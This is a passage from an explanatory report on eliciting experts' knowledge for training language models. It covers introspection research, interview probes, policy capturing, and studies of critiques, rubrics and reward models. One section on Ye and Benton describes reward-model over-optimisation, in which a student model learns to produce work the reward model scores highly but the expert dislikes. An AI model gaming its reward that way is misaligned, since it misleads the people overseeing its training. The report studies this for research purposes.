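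People noticed the switch immediately in only about 13% of these trials. Including trials where they later said they had suspected something, the figure was still only roughly a quarter. In the rest, people explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

Some of these explanations could not have been true, but they sounded like ordinary reasons, so a firm can't judge whether a critique is faithful by how specific or confident it sounds. The experiment doesn't show that most reasons are invented. People were choosing quickly between strangers' faces, with nothing at stake. A physician would probably notice if her review came back with "unsafe" changed to "safe", but she might be less likely to notice a switch between two acceptable answers when she had only slightly preferred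 one. Developers collect many comparisons of that kind.

### Asking what the expert noticed

Ericsson and Simon replied that most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed had asked the wrong questions. In one, an experimenter asked people why they had taken more electric shock than average. They could not have remembered the answer, because they had not been comparing themselves with anyone at the time. Other studies asked people how they would have reacted under different conditions, or asked them to summarise their thinking over many trials. In each case, people found it easier to offer a theory than to search their memory, which sometimes did not contain the answer.

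Their model suggests asking about one specific episode, as soon as possible after it happens, and only about what the person was attending to. They point out that Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are paying attention to and what intermediate results they have reached. A think-aloud protocol is meant to capture this information.

Reports can be very accurate under these conditions. In one study that Ericsson and Simon cite, people sorted cards and gave a reason for each placement, and the reason was consistent with the placement in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But someone sorting cards by a simple rule can keep the whole rule in mind, and a physician who rejects an answer at a glance may not have been thinking of any rule.

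CTA practitioners take much the same approach. A CDM interviewer first establishes what the expert saw and then discusses why they acted. A limited-information task shows what information the expert asks for, regardless of how they explain it later.

This is a good defence of reports about what an expert noticed, but it doesn't extend to claims about what decided the judgment. The physician may accurately remember noticing the drug pair and looking for the test, but not how much either affected her verdict. It is therefore safer to collect statements like "I looked for a kidney test and didn't find one" than "I rejected the answer because there was no kidney test."

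It may also help to let the annotator speak her critique instead of typing it. Ericsson and Simon cite a study of creativity in which people gave markedly different responses in writing than aloud. Writing seemed to make them evaluate and censor their ideas. An annotator who types a critique may similarly leave out a vague first impression that she would have mentioned in conversation.

### How a question can create a cue

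An elicitor who asks, "Did the missing kidney test worry you?" suggests a cue to the physician. A careful doctor should have looked for that test, so she may well say yes even if she had not thought of it until then. The elicitor's notes will then list a cue that played no part in her judgment.

Nisbett and Wilson showed students a short documentary while someone ran a power saw in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on the students' ratings of the film. Afterwards the experimenter apologised for the noise and asked whether it had affected each rating. Of the students who had heard the saw, 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. The apology probably made this answer more likely, because it implied that the noise should have mattered.

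A direct question can also lead people to report an influence they would not have mentioned otherwise, but it doesn't show which reports are true. In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and later named examples of various products. Those who had learned "ocean" with "moon", for instance, were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. On average, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%.

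Almost no one mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. When the experimenter asked about them specifically, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. But for some products, the pairs had an influence that nobody reported. For at least one, the number of students who reported an influence was more than twice the estimated number influenced.

Pressure can have the same effect even if the elicitor doesn't suggest a cue. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who had learned to predict from patterns whether he would win at a wheel of fortune. When experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a rule that didn't fit the patterns.

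CTA probes vary in how leading they are. "What were you looking at?" suggests very little, but "What did you expect to find that wasn't there?" assumes that something was missing, and an annotator who wants to be helpful can always think of something. An elicitor who already knows what is wrong with the answer being critiqued is especially likely to ask leading questions.

Some simple precautions would help. The elicitor can ask open questions before specific ones and say that "nothing" is an acceptable reply. She can also note who mentioned each cue first, so that a developer can give less weight to those the elicitor supplied. Occasionally, she can ask about something that could not have influenced the expert, such as a warning that appears only in another version of the answer. If the expert says it was an influence, the expert's other answers to direct questions deserve less trust.

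### Comparing stated weights with fitted ones

Policy capturing estimates what influences an expert's judgments without relying on her explanations. The researcher collects her judgments of many cases, records the cues in each case, and uses linear regression to find the equation that best predicts her judgments from the cues. The equation usually has this form:

J = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e

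Here J is her judgment of a case, x₁ to xₖ are the values of its k cues, and b₀ is the starting level. The error, e, is the part of her judgment that the equation doesn't predict. Each weight, such as b₁, estimates how much her judgment changes when that cue increases by one unit and the others stay the same. The regression weights are the ones that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

Suppose the physician rates the danger of eight short answers from 0 to 10. Three things vary between the cases: whether the patient takes the two older drugs, whether the kidney test is missing, and whether the answer is clumsily worded. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The ratings are invented.

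| Answer | Drug pair | Test missing | Clumsy wording | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Because the table contains each combination exactly once, each weight is simply the difference between two averages. The four answers with the drug pair have an average rating of 7 and the other four have an average of 2, so the weight for the drug pair is 5. For the missing test, the averages are 5.5 and 3.5, so the weight is 2. The averages for clumsy wording are also 5.5 and 3.5, which gives another weight of 2. The starting level works out at 0, so the fitted equation is:

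Predicted danger = 5 × drug pair + 2 × test missing + 2 × clumsy wording

The equation predicts 9 for answer H, and the physician gave it 10. She then divides 100 points among the three cues to show how much she thinks each one influenced her. To compare the fitted weights with her points, we express each weight as a percentage of their total, which is 9.

| Cue | Stated weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
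| Drug pair | 50 | 56 |
| Test missing | 45 | 22 |
| Clumsy wording | 5 | 22 |

She seems to have underestimated the effect of wording. Clumsy wording raised her rating by 2 points every time, although it doesn't make a drug more dangerous. Nisbett and Wilson found something similar when students watched a lecturer who acted either warmly or coldly. His coldness made students find his accent and appearance irritating, but they insisted that these traits had made them dislike him. A developer would want to know about an effect like this to avoid training a model to share it.

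Her stated weight of 45 for the missing test may not be a mistake, although it also looks like one. The missing test raised her rating by 4 points when the patient was taking the drug pair and made no difference otherwise. The equation has no term for the combination, so it averages these effects and gives the missing test a weight of 2. If she was thinking of patients on the drug pair when she divided the points, her figure was quite reasonable.

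A researcher could add a term for the combination but would first have to suspect that it mattered, and an interview is a good way to discover that. Regression can't give a weight to a cue that nobody has recorded. It also needs many more than eight cases, particularly if cues tend to occur together. If every answer about a patient on the two drugs also lacked a kidney test, regression couldn't separate the effect of the drug combination from the effect of the missing test.

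### Stating a policy and recognising it

Studies that compare stated and fitted weights have mostly found that experts describe their own policies poorly. Nisbett and Wilson cite a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein, which covered mainly clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Every study in it that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies.

Almost all of those studies also found some agreement between the two sets of weights. Nisbett and Wilson do not accept this as proof of self-knowledge, because psychologists and stockbrokers learn in training how much each factor should count. They propose comparing an expert's stated weights with the weights she would have given before seeing the cases, or with those she thinks a typical colleague would use. If those predict her judgments just as well, the agreement is not evidence that she has insight into her own thinking.

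*The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992) found that people could often pick out their own judgment policy from a set, even though such policies are hard to state. This suggests that people state their weights poorly partly because it is hard to turn a judgment into numbers. An elicitor could test recognition in an interview by showing the physician several descriptions of how reviewers judge answers and asking which one sounds most like her.

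But recognizing her own policy can't show that she knows what caused each judgment. She could pick it out because she remembers which cues she looked at most, or because the others are obviously wrong. A colleague who had seen none of her work could try to pick it out too, to show how much of her success came from elimination.

The most relevant evidence comes from *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), which asked 32 British family doctors to pick out their own prescribing policies from among their colleagues'. The doctors identified the policies they had stated no better than the ones researchers had fitted to their decisions.

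In a second study, the researchers recorded which information 30 doctors selected while deciding whether to prescribe. The doctors' ratings of how much each item had influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had selected, but not the pattern of what they had used according to the fitted equations. The doctors may have known what they had paid attention to and assumed that it had influenced them. This supports asking experts what they noticed, but it is also a reason not to infer from their answers what decided the case.

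The fitted weights may also be wrong. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two attempts to reconstruct the same policy. If the results disagree, the expert may lack self-knowledge, the equation may be the wrong kind, or the questions may not let her describe what she did. For example, the physician who gave the missing test 45 points was asked for a single weight, so she had no way to say, "It matters only if he takes those drugs."

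### Testing the text on new cases

Another approach is to ask how well an expert's words predict her later judgments. In a held-out prediction test, the researcher chooses new cases that the elicited text does not discuss and records the expert's judgment of each. A person or model then tries to predict those judgments, with and without the text. The result is a simple subtraction:

Gain = accuracy with the elicited text − accuracy of the best baseline

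A baseline is a prediction made without the elicited text. One baseline is the same model's prediction with no information about the expert, and another is the verdict that most other experts gave. A test of probing should also include a baseline prediction made from the expert's unprompted critique. Suppose a model correctly predicts 70 of the physician's next 100 verdicts with no text from her, 74 with her ordinary critiques, and 78 with material from interviews. The gain from the interviews should be measured against the best baseline, so if that is 74, they added 4 percentage points.

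Ericsson and Simon describe an early experiment in which people learned a category from examples, wrote down a rule for it and sorted a set of test items. A week later, they sorted the items again using only their written rules, and strangers sorted them using the same rules. The learners' new sorts matched the strangers' more closely than they matched their own original sorts.

The learners had apparently used something in the original task that they did not write down. The rules averaged about eight words, even shorter than the physician's original critique. But all the sorts agreed fairly well, so the rules contained most of what mattered.

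A held-out test can be run without deciding whether an expert has correctly identified what caused her judgment, but a cue can predict a judgment without causing it. If clumsy answers also tend to contain drug errors, a critique that mentions only the errors could predict her verdicts well even if the wording influenced her. So some test cases should come in pairs that are identical except for one cue, like answers G and H. If she names a cue as decisive but gives the same verdict with and without it, her explanation is probably wrong.

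A failed test is also hard to interpret. The text may lack the necessary information, or the model may have missed or misused it. The expert may judge similar cases inconsistently, and then no text could predict her judgments well. Having her judge some cases twice would show how much accuracy is possible.

### An hour of questions and 25 dilemmas

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) ran a held-out prediction test with 46 adults. A language model asked each person ten open questions about topics such as fears, relationships and conflicts of values, then three to five follow-up questions based on the answers. It then wrote a summary of the person. Participants typed their replies, and a session took about an hour.

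They then answered 25 invented dilemmas, each a choice between competing values or obligations with no correct answer. Another model, GPT-5, predicted each person's choices from different parts of the interview. The researchers compared its accuracy with that of the same model given no information about the person, and with that of guessing the answer most other participants had chosen.

| Basis for the prediction | People | Accuracy |
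|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 46 | 0.392 |
| Answers to the ten main questions | 46 | 0.395 |
| Whole interview, with adaptive follow-ups | 46 | 0.400 |
| The interviewing model's summary | 46 | 0.388 |
| Majority answer | 46 | 0.407 |
| Ten main answers and four fixed follow-ups | 26 | 0.394 |

The whole interview predicted people's choices no better than the majority answer did. The study was small, but its confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points.

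Adaptive questions did no better than fixed ones. The 26 people in the second group also answered four follow-up questions that were the same for everyone, such as one about when they had broken a rule they usually followed. For these people, accuracy was 0.402 with the adaptive follow-ups and 0.394 with the fixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fixed questions were at some disadvantage because people answered them after the dilemmas and gave somewhat shorter answers.

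Su and colleagues had a third model, Claude Opus 5.5, look for the causes of 453 wrong predictions made from the whole interviews. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. It attributed the rest to GPT-5 overlooking relevant evidence, failing to combine it, or drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Another model assigned the same category to 91% of the errors, but no human checked the labels.

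The researchers also had Claude read the transcripts without seeing the participants' answers or GPT-5's predictions. Claude found relevant evidence for 52% of the person-dilemma pairs, but most of it was weak. Where there was evidence, the option the evidence favoured matched the person's choice 35% of the time, compared with 48% for the majority answer.

Knowing the outcome seems to have strongly affected what Claude counted as evidence. When it knew the results, it found evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions and 15% of the wrong ones. When it didn't know them, the transcripts it judged to contain evidence were not reliably easier for GPT-5 to predict from. Someone who checks critiques after seeing the expert's verdict could easily make the same mistake and decide that the reasons fit because they already know the verdict.

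The interviews did contain some information about the participants. GPT-5 made two guesses at each person's self-reported personality type, and one of them was right 32.6% of the time without the adaptive follow-ups and 54.3% of the time with them. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal general traits but not how a person will settle a particular conflict.

The participants may also have been hard to predict because their choices were inconsistent. The questionnaire included five pairs of questions that posed the same trade-off in different forms, and people took the same position on both questions in only about a third of the pairs. The wording differed within each pair, so this doesn't measure how often they would repeat an answer to an identical question.

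These results don't show that CTA interviews would fail with experts. The participants were laypeople making choices about values, and the interviewer asked general questions about their lives. Nobody took them through a dilemma and asked what they had noticed or expected, or which option they had nearly chosen. A similar test with the physician would interview her about her values and fears, then use a model to predict her opinion of trimethoprim from her answers.

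Su and colleagues suggest using short scenarios that resemble the decisions a model will have to predict, and asking about past behaviour instead of ideals. CTA probes about a case on the screen would come closer to this than their interview did, but the probes would need to pass the same kind of test.

The choice of cases would also matter more with experts, because their shared training makes the majority answer a good prediction of any one expert's answer. If nine out of ten physicians would call the trimethoprim answer unsafe, a model can predict a physician's verdict without knowing anything about her. An interview can improve the predictions only on answers where physicians disagree or where the model would otherwise predict the wrong verdict. If the test includes too few of those answers, even an excellent interview will appear to add nothing.

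## Does a model learn more from a critique that says more?

Suppose that after an interview, the physician's critique reads, "He already takes lisinopril and spironolactone, so trimethoprim could raise his potassium dangerously, even over three days. The answer should have asked for a recent kidney test." The extra detail is worth paying for only if it changes what a model learns.

Whether a model learns more from a more detailed critique depends partly on how the developer uses it. The developer can train a model to write such critiques, or show a model the critique, ask for a better answer and train on that answer. Critiques can also be used to write a rubric or to train a reward model, which scores answers in place of the expert. Each method keeps only some of the physician's detail.

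### Training on the critique itself

A model trained to reproduce a critique learns to write every word of it, so all the detail survives, at least as text. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with a method called critique-augmented agentic fine-tuning (CAFT). The student models had to complete multi-step tasks, either handling airline and retail customer service or buying a product from a simulated online shop.

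Each student attempted every training task 16 times. Gemma 4 31B, acting as the expert, then reviewed each step. For each mistake, it wrote a critique and the action the student should have taken. The researchers trained the students on this material in four ways, and the table gives average success over four students and two kinds of task.

| Training | What the student sees | What it learns to write | Average success |
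|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.8% |
| Action distillation | The task up to the mistake | The corrected action | 51.2% |
| Correction only | The task, the mistake and a message that the step was wrong | The corrected action | 52.5% |
| Critique only | The same | The critique | 57.4% |
| Full CAFT | The same | The critique, then the corrected action | 59.5% |

Full CAFT beat action distillation in all eight combinations of student and task, by about 8 points on average. Critique-only training beat correction-only training by about 5 points, although it never taught the student the right action for the critiqued steps. The students neither received nor wrote critiques during the final tests, so learning to explain mistakes seems to have improved their actions.

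Much of the gain comes from one student, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, which succeeded in the shop 31.6% of the time after action distillation and 58.9% after full CAFT. Without that result, the average gain falls to 5.6 points, and the advantage of critique-only training falls to 3.1. A critique is also longer than a corrected action and may describe the right action in words, and none of the four variants used an equally long text without an explanation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding an explanation to a correction helps, but it doesn't show that a full explanation is better than a brief one.

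Imitation worked less well with critiques written by people. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judge models, which compare two answers, write a critique and pick the better answer. Training the judges to imitate 12,000 human critiques from the public dataset HelpSteer3 lowered one model's average score on seven benchmarks from 62.9 to 61.4 and raised another's from 63.1 to 65.2. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only picking the answer people preferred gave scores of 65.9 and 67.4, though it used five times as many examples.

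### What the critic knew

Zeng and colleagues also tested what their expert model needed to write useful critiques. They had given it information that the student never saw, including the correct actions, the scoring criteria and the simulated customer's hidden situation. They had also given it a detailed prompt describing the kinds of mistake to look for, such as changing the wrong order or skipping a required check.

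Removing the privileged information lowered success on the customer service tasks by 7.5 points, averaged over three students. Keeping that information but replacing the detailed prompt with a minimal one lowered it by only 2.7 points. Most of that smaller drop came from the weakest student, and Nemotron did slightly better with the minimal prompt.

This suggests that the information a critic has may matter more than how someone asks for the critique. Gemma 4 31B improved even as its own critic, gaining 4.3 points in customer service and 7.9 in the shop from critiques it wrote with access to the answers.

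The experiment does not show that human experts lack unsaid knowledge, or that probes would fail to draw it out. Its result looks discouraging for cognitive task analysis at first, since a probe is a better way of asking, but the critic was a language model, and all its extra knowledge was text that the researchers had put in its prompt. The physician already has her knowledge from years of practice and leaves some of it out. If the critic's knowledge matters as much as it seems to, getting more of an expert's knowledge onto the page could be valuable.

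The 7.5 points also overstate the effect on the critiques themselves. The privileged information helped the expert model decide which steps were wrong and what the student should have done, so removing it made the verdicts and corrections worse too.

### Using the critique to get a better answer

A developer can instead show a model its own answer and the critique, ask for a revision, and train on the revision. The critique then affects training only through what it changes in the answer. The revised answer may recommend a safer antibiotic without reflecting the physician's thought about a three-day course.

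Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, built this step into reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes the model more likely to produce the kinds that score well. In their method, Critique-GRPO, the model revises its answers only when all of its first attempts at a question have failed.

Before using it, they took a model that had stopped improving with scores alone and gathered the training questions it had failed on all four attempts, 29% of the total. They then gave the model one of three kinds of critique and let it try again. The last column shows how the same base model scored on eight reasoning benchmarks after training with each kind of critique.

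| Critique | Failed questions it then solved | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 7.1% | 44.6 |
| "Incorrect", plus the right answer | 6.9% | 45.3 |
| A model's step-by-step review | 55.4% | 47.1 |

Reviewing the model's steps helped it a great deal, but telling it the right answer helped no more than telling it that it was wrong. The physician's first critique, "Unsafe antibiotic for this patient; should have offered an alternative," is closer to the top of this table than the bottom.

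The gap was much smaller after training. Training with the bare "incorrect" did somewhat better than the best comparison method that used only scores, which reached 42.7, and the step-by-step reviews added only 2.5 points more. A critique can greatly help a model fix one answer but improve its later work much less.

### Turning the critique into a reward

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) converts a critique into rewards for particular phrases. GPT-4o critiques an answer and quotes the phrases it labels good or bad. Each token (a word or part of a word) gets +1 in a good phrase, −1 in a bad phrase, and 0 elsewhere. A reward model learns to produce both the critique and the labels, but only the labels train the model that writes the answers.

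These labels preserve where a fault is but not why it is a fault or how serious it is, so a dangerous prescription and a clumsy phrase would both get −1.

Omissions are especially hard to label because there are no words to mark. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a character's worry about having his manuscript rejected. The labels penalise "first time author" and "finding a good editor" instead. The physician's point about the missing kidney test would be just as hard to attach to a phrase.

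Wang and colleagues also tried human-written feedback, using a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. The resulting summaries scored 0.286 for overlap with reference summaries, compared with 0.291 when GPT-4o supplied the feedback. The scores are nearly equal, but summarising a Reddit post needs little specialist judgment, so the result is weak evidence about critiques from physicians.

A reward model can also learn from the whole text. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to train a model when an expert has time to judge only a small share of its output. Claude Opus models stood in for the human expert. The small model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories in one setting, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments in the other.

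The student trains against a reward model, which only imitates the expert. After a while the student learns to produce work that the reward model scores highly but the expert would not like, a problem called over-optimisation. The developer therefore collects fresh written feedback on the student's latest work, updates the reward model and continues training. Ye and Benton measured what share of the possible improvement this recovered, where 100% is the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores.

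For stories, reward models trained on the expert's full written feedback recovered all of the improvement with a third as many expert judgments, and about 80% with as few as a twentieth. For research plans, they recovered all of it with a tenth as many. For stories, a reward model trained only on the expert's scores was much easier to exploit, and over-optimisation began within 200 training steps after every update.

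In another test, the reward model learned as much from the written feedback alone as from the feedback and the score together, so the feedback apparently already contained the useful information in the score. The reward models trained on text also wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, while the scores-only model produced a number directly. Some of the difference between them may come from that reasoning. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

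### Writing down the expert's criteria

A rubric preserves the rule behind a critique but usually not the case that prompted it. Ye and Benton also tried rubrics, which the expert model wrote from ten examples at a time. The rubrics recovered about 35% of the improvement in both settings. For research plans, that was no better than giving the reward model the expert's basic grading instructions, which recovered 39%.

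Li and colleagues had more success by making a small rubric for each pair of answers. A strong language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the human critiques into lists of key points that any good critique of the pair should cover. A second model learned to write such lists for another 48,000 pairs that had no human critique. During training, the judge model's own critiques earned a score based on these points:

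Score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of points the critique covers correctly, u is the number it misses and e is the number it gets wrong. Suppose the list for the trimethoprim answer contains the drug combination, the missing kidney test and the danger of even a short course. A critique that identifies the combination, omits the test and calls three days safe has one point of each kind, so it would score 2 / (2 + 1 + 2), or 0.4. This method keeps the physician's observations separate but weights them equally.

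This raised the two judge models' benchmark averages to 69.2 and 70.3, about 3 points above training on preferences alone. Another method, which reduced each comparison with the same human critiques to a single similarity score, reached only 66.3 and 67.2. The same 12,000 critiques therefore added about 3 points or almost nothing, depending on how the researchers used them. Some of the gain may have come from Qwen3.7-Max, which wrote the key points and may have added information that wasn't in the human critiques.

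The improved judge also helped train other models. A model trained against it rose from 15.2 to 21.4 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests. A model trained against a judge that had learned only from preferences scored 19.2.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) turns inline comments, the kind a reviewer leaves beside a passage, into a rubric. A language model drafts the rubric from a collection of these comments. Then, in each of ten rounds, it uses the rubric to predict what the reviewer said about particular passages, compares its predictions with the real comments, and revises the rubric. Each item records when a concern applies, what to say about it, where it stops applying, and some examples. Such a rubric could keep a condition like "only if the patient takes both drugs", which a score would lose.

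The final test resembled a held-out prediction test, but the model predicted comments instead of verdicts on new documents. Another model scored each prediction from 0 to 10 for how well it matched the reference comment. Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft of the rubric and 4.93 with the final version.

Only two of those tasks used comments written by people. For research proposals, all reviewed by one person, the score rose from 3.00 to 3.42, a gain smaller than the variation between runs without a rubric. For essays, it rose from 7.98 to 8.71. The average gain on these two tasks was about 0.6 points, compared with about 2.4 on the other seven. For those seven, a model had written the comments from existing rubrics, which presumably made a rubric easier to recover.

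No method of this kind can recover a cue the reviewer never wrote down. If the physician only ever writes "unsafe antibiotic", the rubric may contain an instruction to flag unsafe antibiotics but none on how to recognise one.

### Longer or more specific?

The step-by-step reviews that Zhang and colleagues used were longer and more informative than the bare "incorrect", so their results can't separate the effect of length from that of content. The evidence on length alone is weak. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) reports that longer critiques from one model went with better revisions of web pages, with an average score of 38.5 for the shortest critiques and 54.0 for the longest. The pattern was weaker or uneven for other critics. The study also didn't control length, so the longer critiques may have been about pages with more obvious faults. Longer critiques can also be less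 useful. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), one kind of critic gave more thorough analysis but vaguer suggestions for what to change.

There are better tests of whether specific critiques help. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) compared training with critiques of the actual answer to training with generic critiques. The specific critiques gave gains of 1.5, 5.0 and 4.4 points on three mathematics benchmarks. The two larger gains came from tests of 40 and 30 problems, so each amounts to only one or two more problems solved. Irrelevant critiques did worse than generic ones on one of the tests, which suggests that the model was using what the critiques said.

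*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using a teacher model that sees a critique while scoring a student model's writing. The student averaged 54.7 on six benchmarks when the teacher saw a real critique, 52.9 with a generic one and 52.3 with none. The advantage disappeared when the limit on answer length was halved.

Models wrote all the critiques in these comparisons, and models write much longer critiques than people do. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), human critiques of images averaged 54 words, while one model's averaged between 131 and 339, depending on the prompt. The physician's fuller critique has 27 words. A comparison between models' long critiques is weak evidence of whether 27 words from a physician are better than ten.

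No published experiment appears to vary the length or specificity of human experts' critiques and measure what a model learns from them. The closest is by Li and colleagues, who varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000 and found steady improvement, but did not vary how detailed each critique was or compare experts with other annotators.

Researchers could test this directly by training one model on experts' ordinary critiques and another on the same experts' probed critiques of the same answers, with the verdicts unchanged. They would need to try more than one training method, because a method that gets almost nothing from 12,000 human critiques might also get nothing from better ones.

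## What happened when expert interviews were used to make material for language models?

None of the critiques in those experiments came from an interview. In three other trials, two on primary-school mathematics and one on fiction, at least some of the material came from someone questioning an expert.

### Three questions for mathematics teachers

*Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used transcripts from an online tutoring service where novice tutors taught first- to fifth-grade children by text chat. Tutors often replied to a wrong answer with a stock phrase such as "good try", so the researchers could find mistakes by searching for those phrases.

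Two experienced teachers helped the researchers work out how an expert would respond. A researcher gave the teachers about 20 conversations at a time, and they rewrote each tutor's reply to make it more useful and caring. They then met to discuss the rewrites using three questions: what had the teachers noticed, how did they want to react, and why? Patterns began to emerge after four meetings. Two more teachers later tried out the result, which the researchers called Bridge.

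Bridge divides a teacher's response into three decisions. The teacher infers the type of error (such as a guess or a careless slip), picks a strategy (such as giving a hint), and identifies the intention behind it (such as diagnosing the mistake). The options are seven types of error, eleven strategies and eleven intentions.

The interviews were closer to ACTA's simulation interview than to the CDM, because the teachers had each case in front of them and had just acted on it. The question about noticing probes for cues, but Bridge's options discard most of the cues it can recover. In one conversation, a child says that 20 times 6 is 110. Wang and colleagues explain that this could be a careless slip, because an answer above 100 suggests that the child knows how to multiply. Bridge labels the error only as "careless", which leaves out the cue that a novice tutor could learn to look for.

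Teachers then applied Bridge to 700 conversations, recording their decisions and writing the replies they would have sent. Once trained, they spent two to ten minutes on each conversation.

### What the teachers' decisions added

The researchers tested Bridge by putting decisions into the prompts of three language models. Teachers recruited online then compared each model's reply with the original tutor's, without knowing the source of either, and said which they would rather use. A score of 2 means they much preferred the model's reply, −2 means they much preferred the tutor's, and 0 means they had no preference.

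| Decisions in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| The expert's, for that conversation | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| The model's own, from Bridge's options | 1.02 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Random choices from Bridge's options | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The experts' decisions raised GPT-4's score by 0.41 points. Wang and colleagues report this as a 76% improvement, which makes a moderate gain on a scale from −2 to 2 sound very large. Random decisions lowered the score, so the gain did not come simply from having more text in the prompt. (The paper's abstract says that random decisions made GPT-4's replies 97% worse than expert decisions did, but its table gives a drop of about two-thirds.)

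However, GPT-4 did at least as well when it made its own decisions. It seems to have benefited less from an expert's judgment of the particular case than from the lists of options, or just from having to consider the child's error before replying. The researchers can't tell which of these last two helped because they never had GPT-4 reason in its own way before it replied.

GPT-3.5 benefited from the experts' decisions but not from its own. When it made its own, it overwhelmingly chose to correct the mistake, and raters liked its replies less than when it had no decisions to follow. Llama 2 gained more from its own decisions than from the experts'. According to the paper, expert decisions significantly improved every model's overall score, which averages preference with ratings for usefulness, care and sounding human. But in the paper's table, Llama 2's score falls slightly with expert decisions,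 from 0.53 to 0.49.

The experts' own replies had a preference score of 1.26, higher than any model's, so the three labels probably left out some of the experts' skill. When a child said that 15 minus 6 was 11, the expert counted down from 15 with the child, one number at a time. GPT-4 with the expert's decisions split 15 into 10 and 5 and then gave the answer. GPT-4 without any decisions congratulated the child on being right.

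The researchers also didn't collect the teachers' unaided explanations of how they handle mistakes or test them in the same prompts as Bridge. That comparison matters most for critiques. Bridge may contain more than the teachers would have written unaided, but the results don't show that it does.

### Inferring guidance from what experts did

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could write better guidance by studying experts' behaviour. They took 320 of the Bridge conversations, each with the novice's reply and the expert's, and asked GPT-4o to extract the experts' thinking from them as a series of steps.

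GPT-4o wrote eight steps for the tutor: identify the mistake, acknowledge the student's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, offer an example, encourage another attempt, check for understanding and end with praise. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write one set of guidance without seeing any conversations, and another from the conversations but with only three steps, to match Bridge.

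In the first study, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to 122 new conversations, then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded. In the second study, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics read one kind of guidance, or none, and each replied to five conversations. GPT-4o scored these replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers subtracted each score from the score of an expert's reply to the same conversation.

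| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Novices' remaining gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Bridge, from interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, in three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, in any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The eight-step guidance did best in both studies. It beat Bridge by 0.246 points for GPT-4o's replies and narrowed the gap between novices and experts by a further 0.517. The novices' average was slightly above the experts', but the difference was well within the margin of error.

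Bridge did no better than the guidance GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations. This suggests that what the interviews produced, at least in this form, gave the model little it didn't already have. But advice on teaching arithmetic to children is easy to find, and a model has probably been trained on a great deal of it. Interviews might add more in a field with less published advice.

### Did the model explain the experts better?

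The title of Cho and colleagues' paper claims more than their results support. In the first study, GPT-4o wrote the guidance, followed it and scored the replies, so it may have given higher scores to its own way of writing. The researchers had a different model, Grok 4 Fast, score the same replies and got much the same result. They also repeated the whole first study with two newer Claude models, and the eight-step guidance again beat Bridge. Bridge did better with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model.

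The researchers also asked eight experienced tutors to rate 40 of the replies. The correlation between GPT-4o's ranking and the tutors' was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. This suggests that GPT-4o is a reasonable judge of how caring a reply is, but is less reliable on usefulness.

GPT-4o's scores for the experts are also odd. Going by the reported differences, it rated the experts' replies only about 0.04 points above its own unguided ones. The human teachers in the Bridge trial had given the experts an overall score twice that of unguided GPT-4. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4o is a newer model and Cho and colleagues changed the definition of usefulness. But if GPT-4o's scores barely separate experts from an unguided model, there is some reason to doubt them as a measure of which guidance captures expertise.

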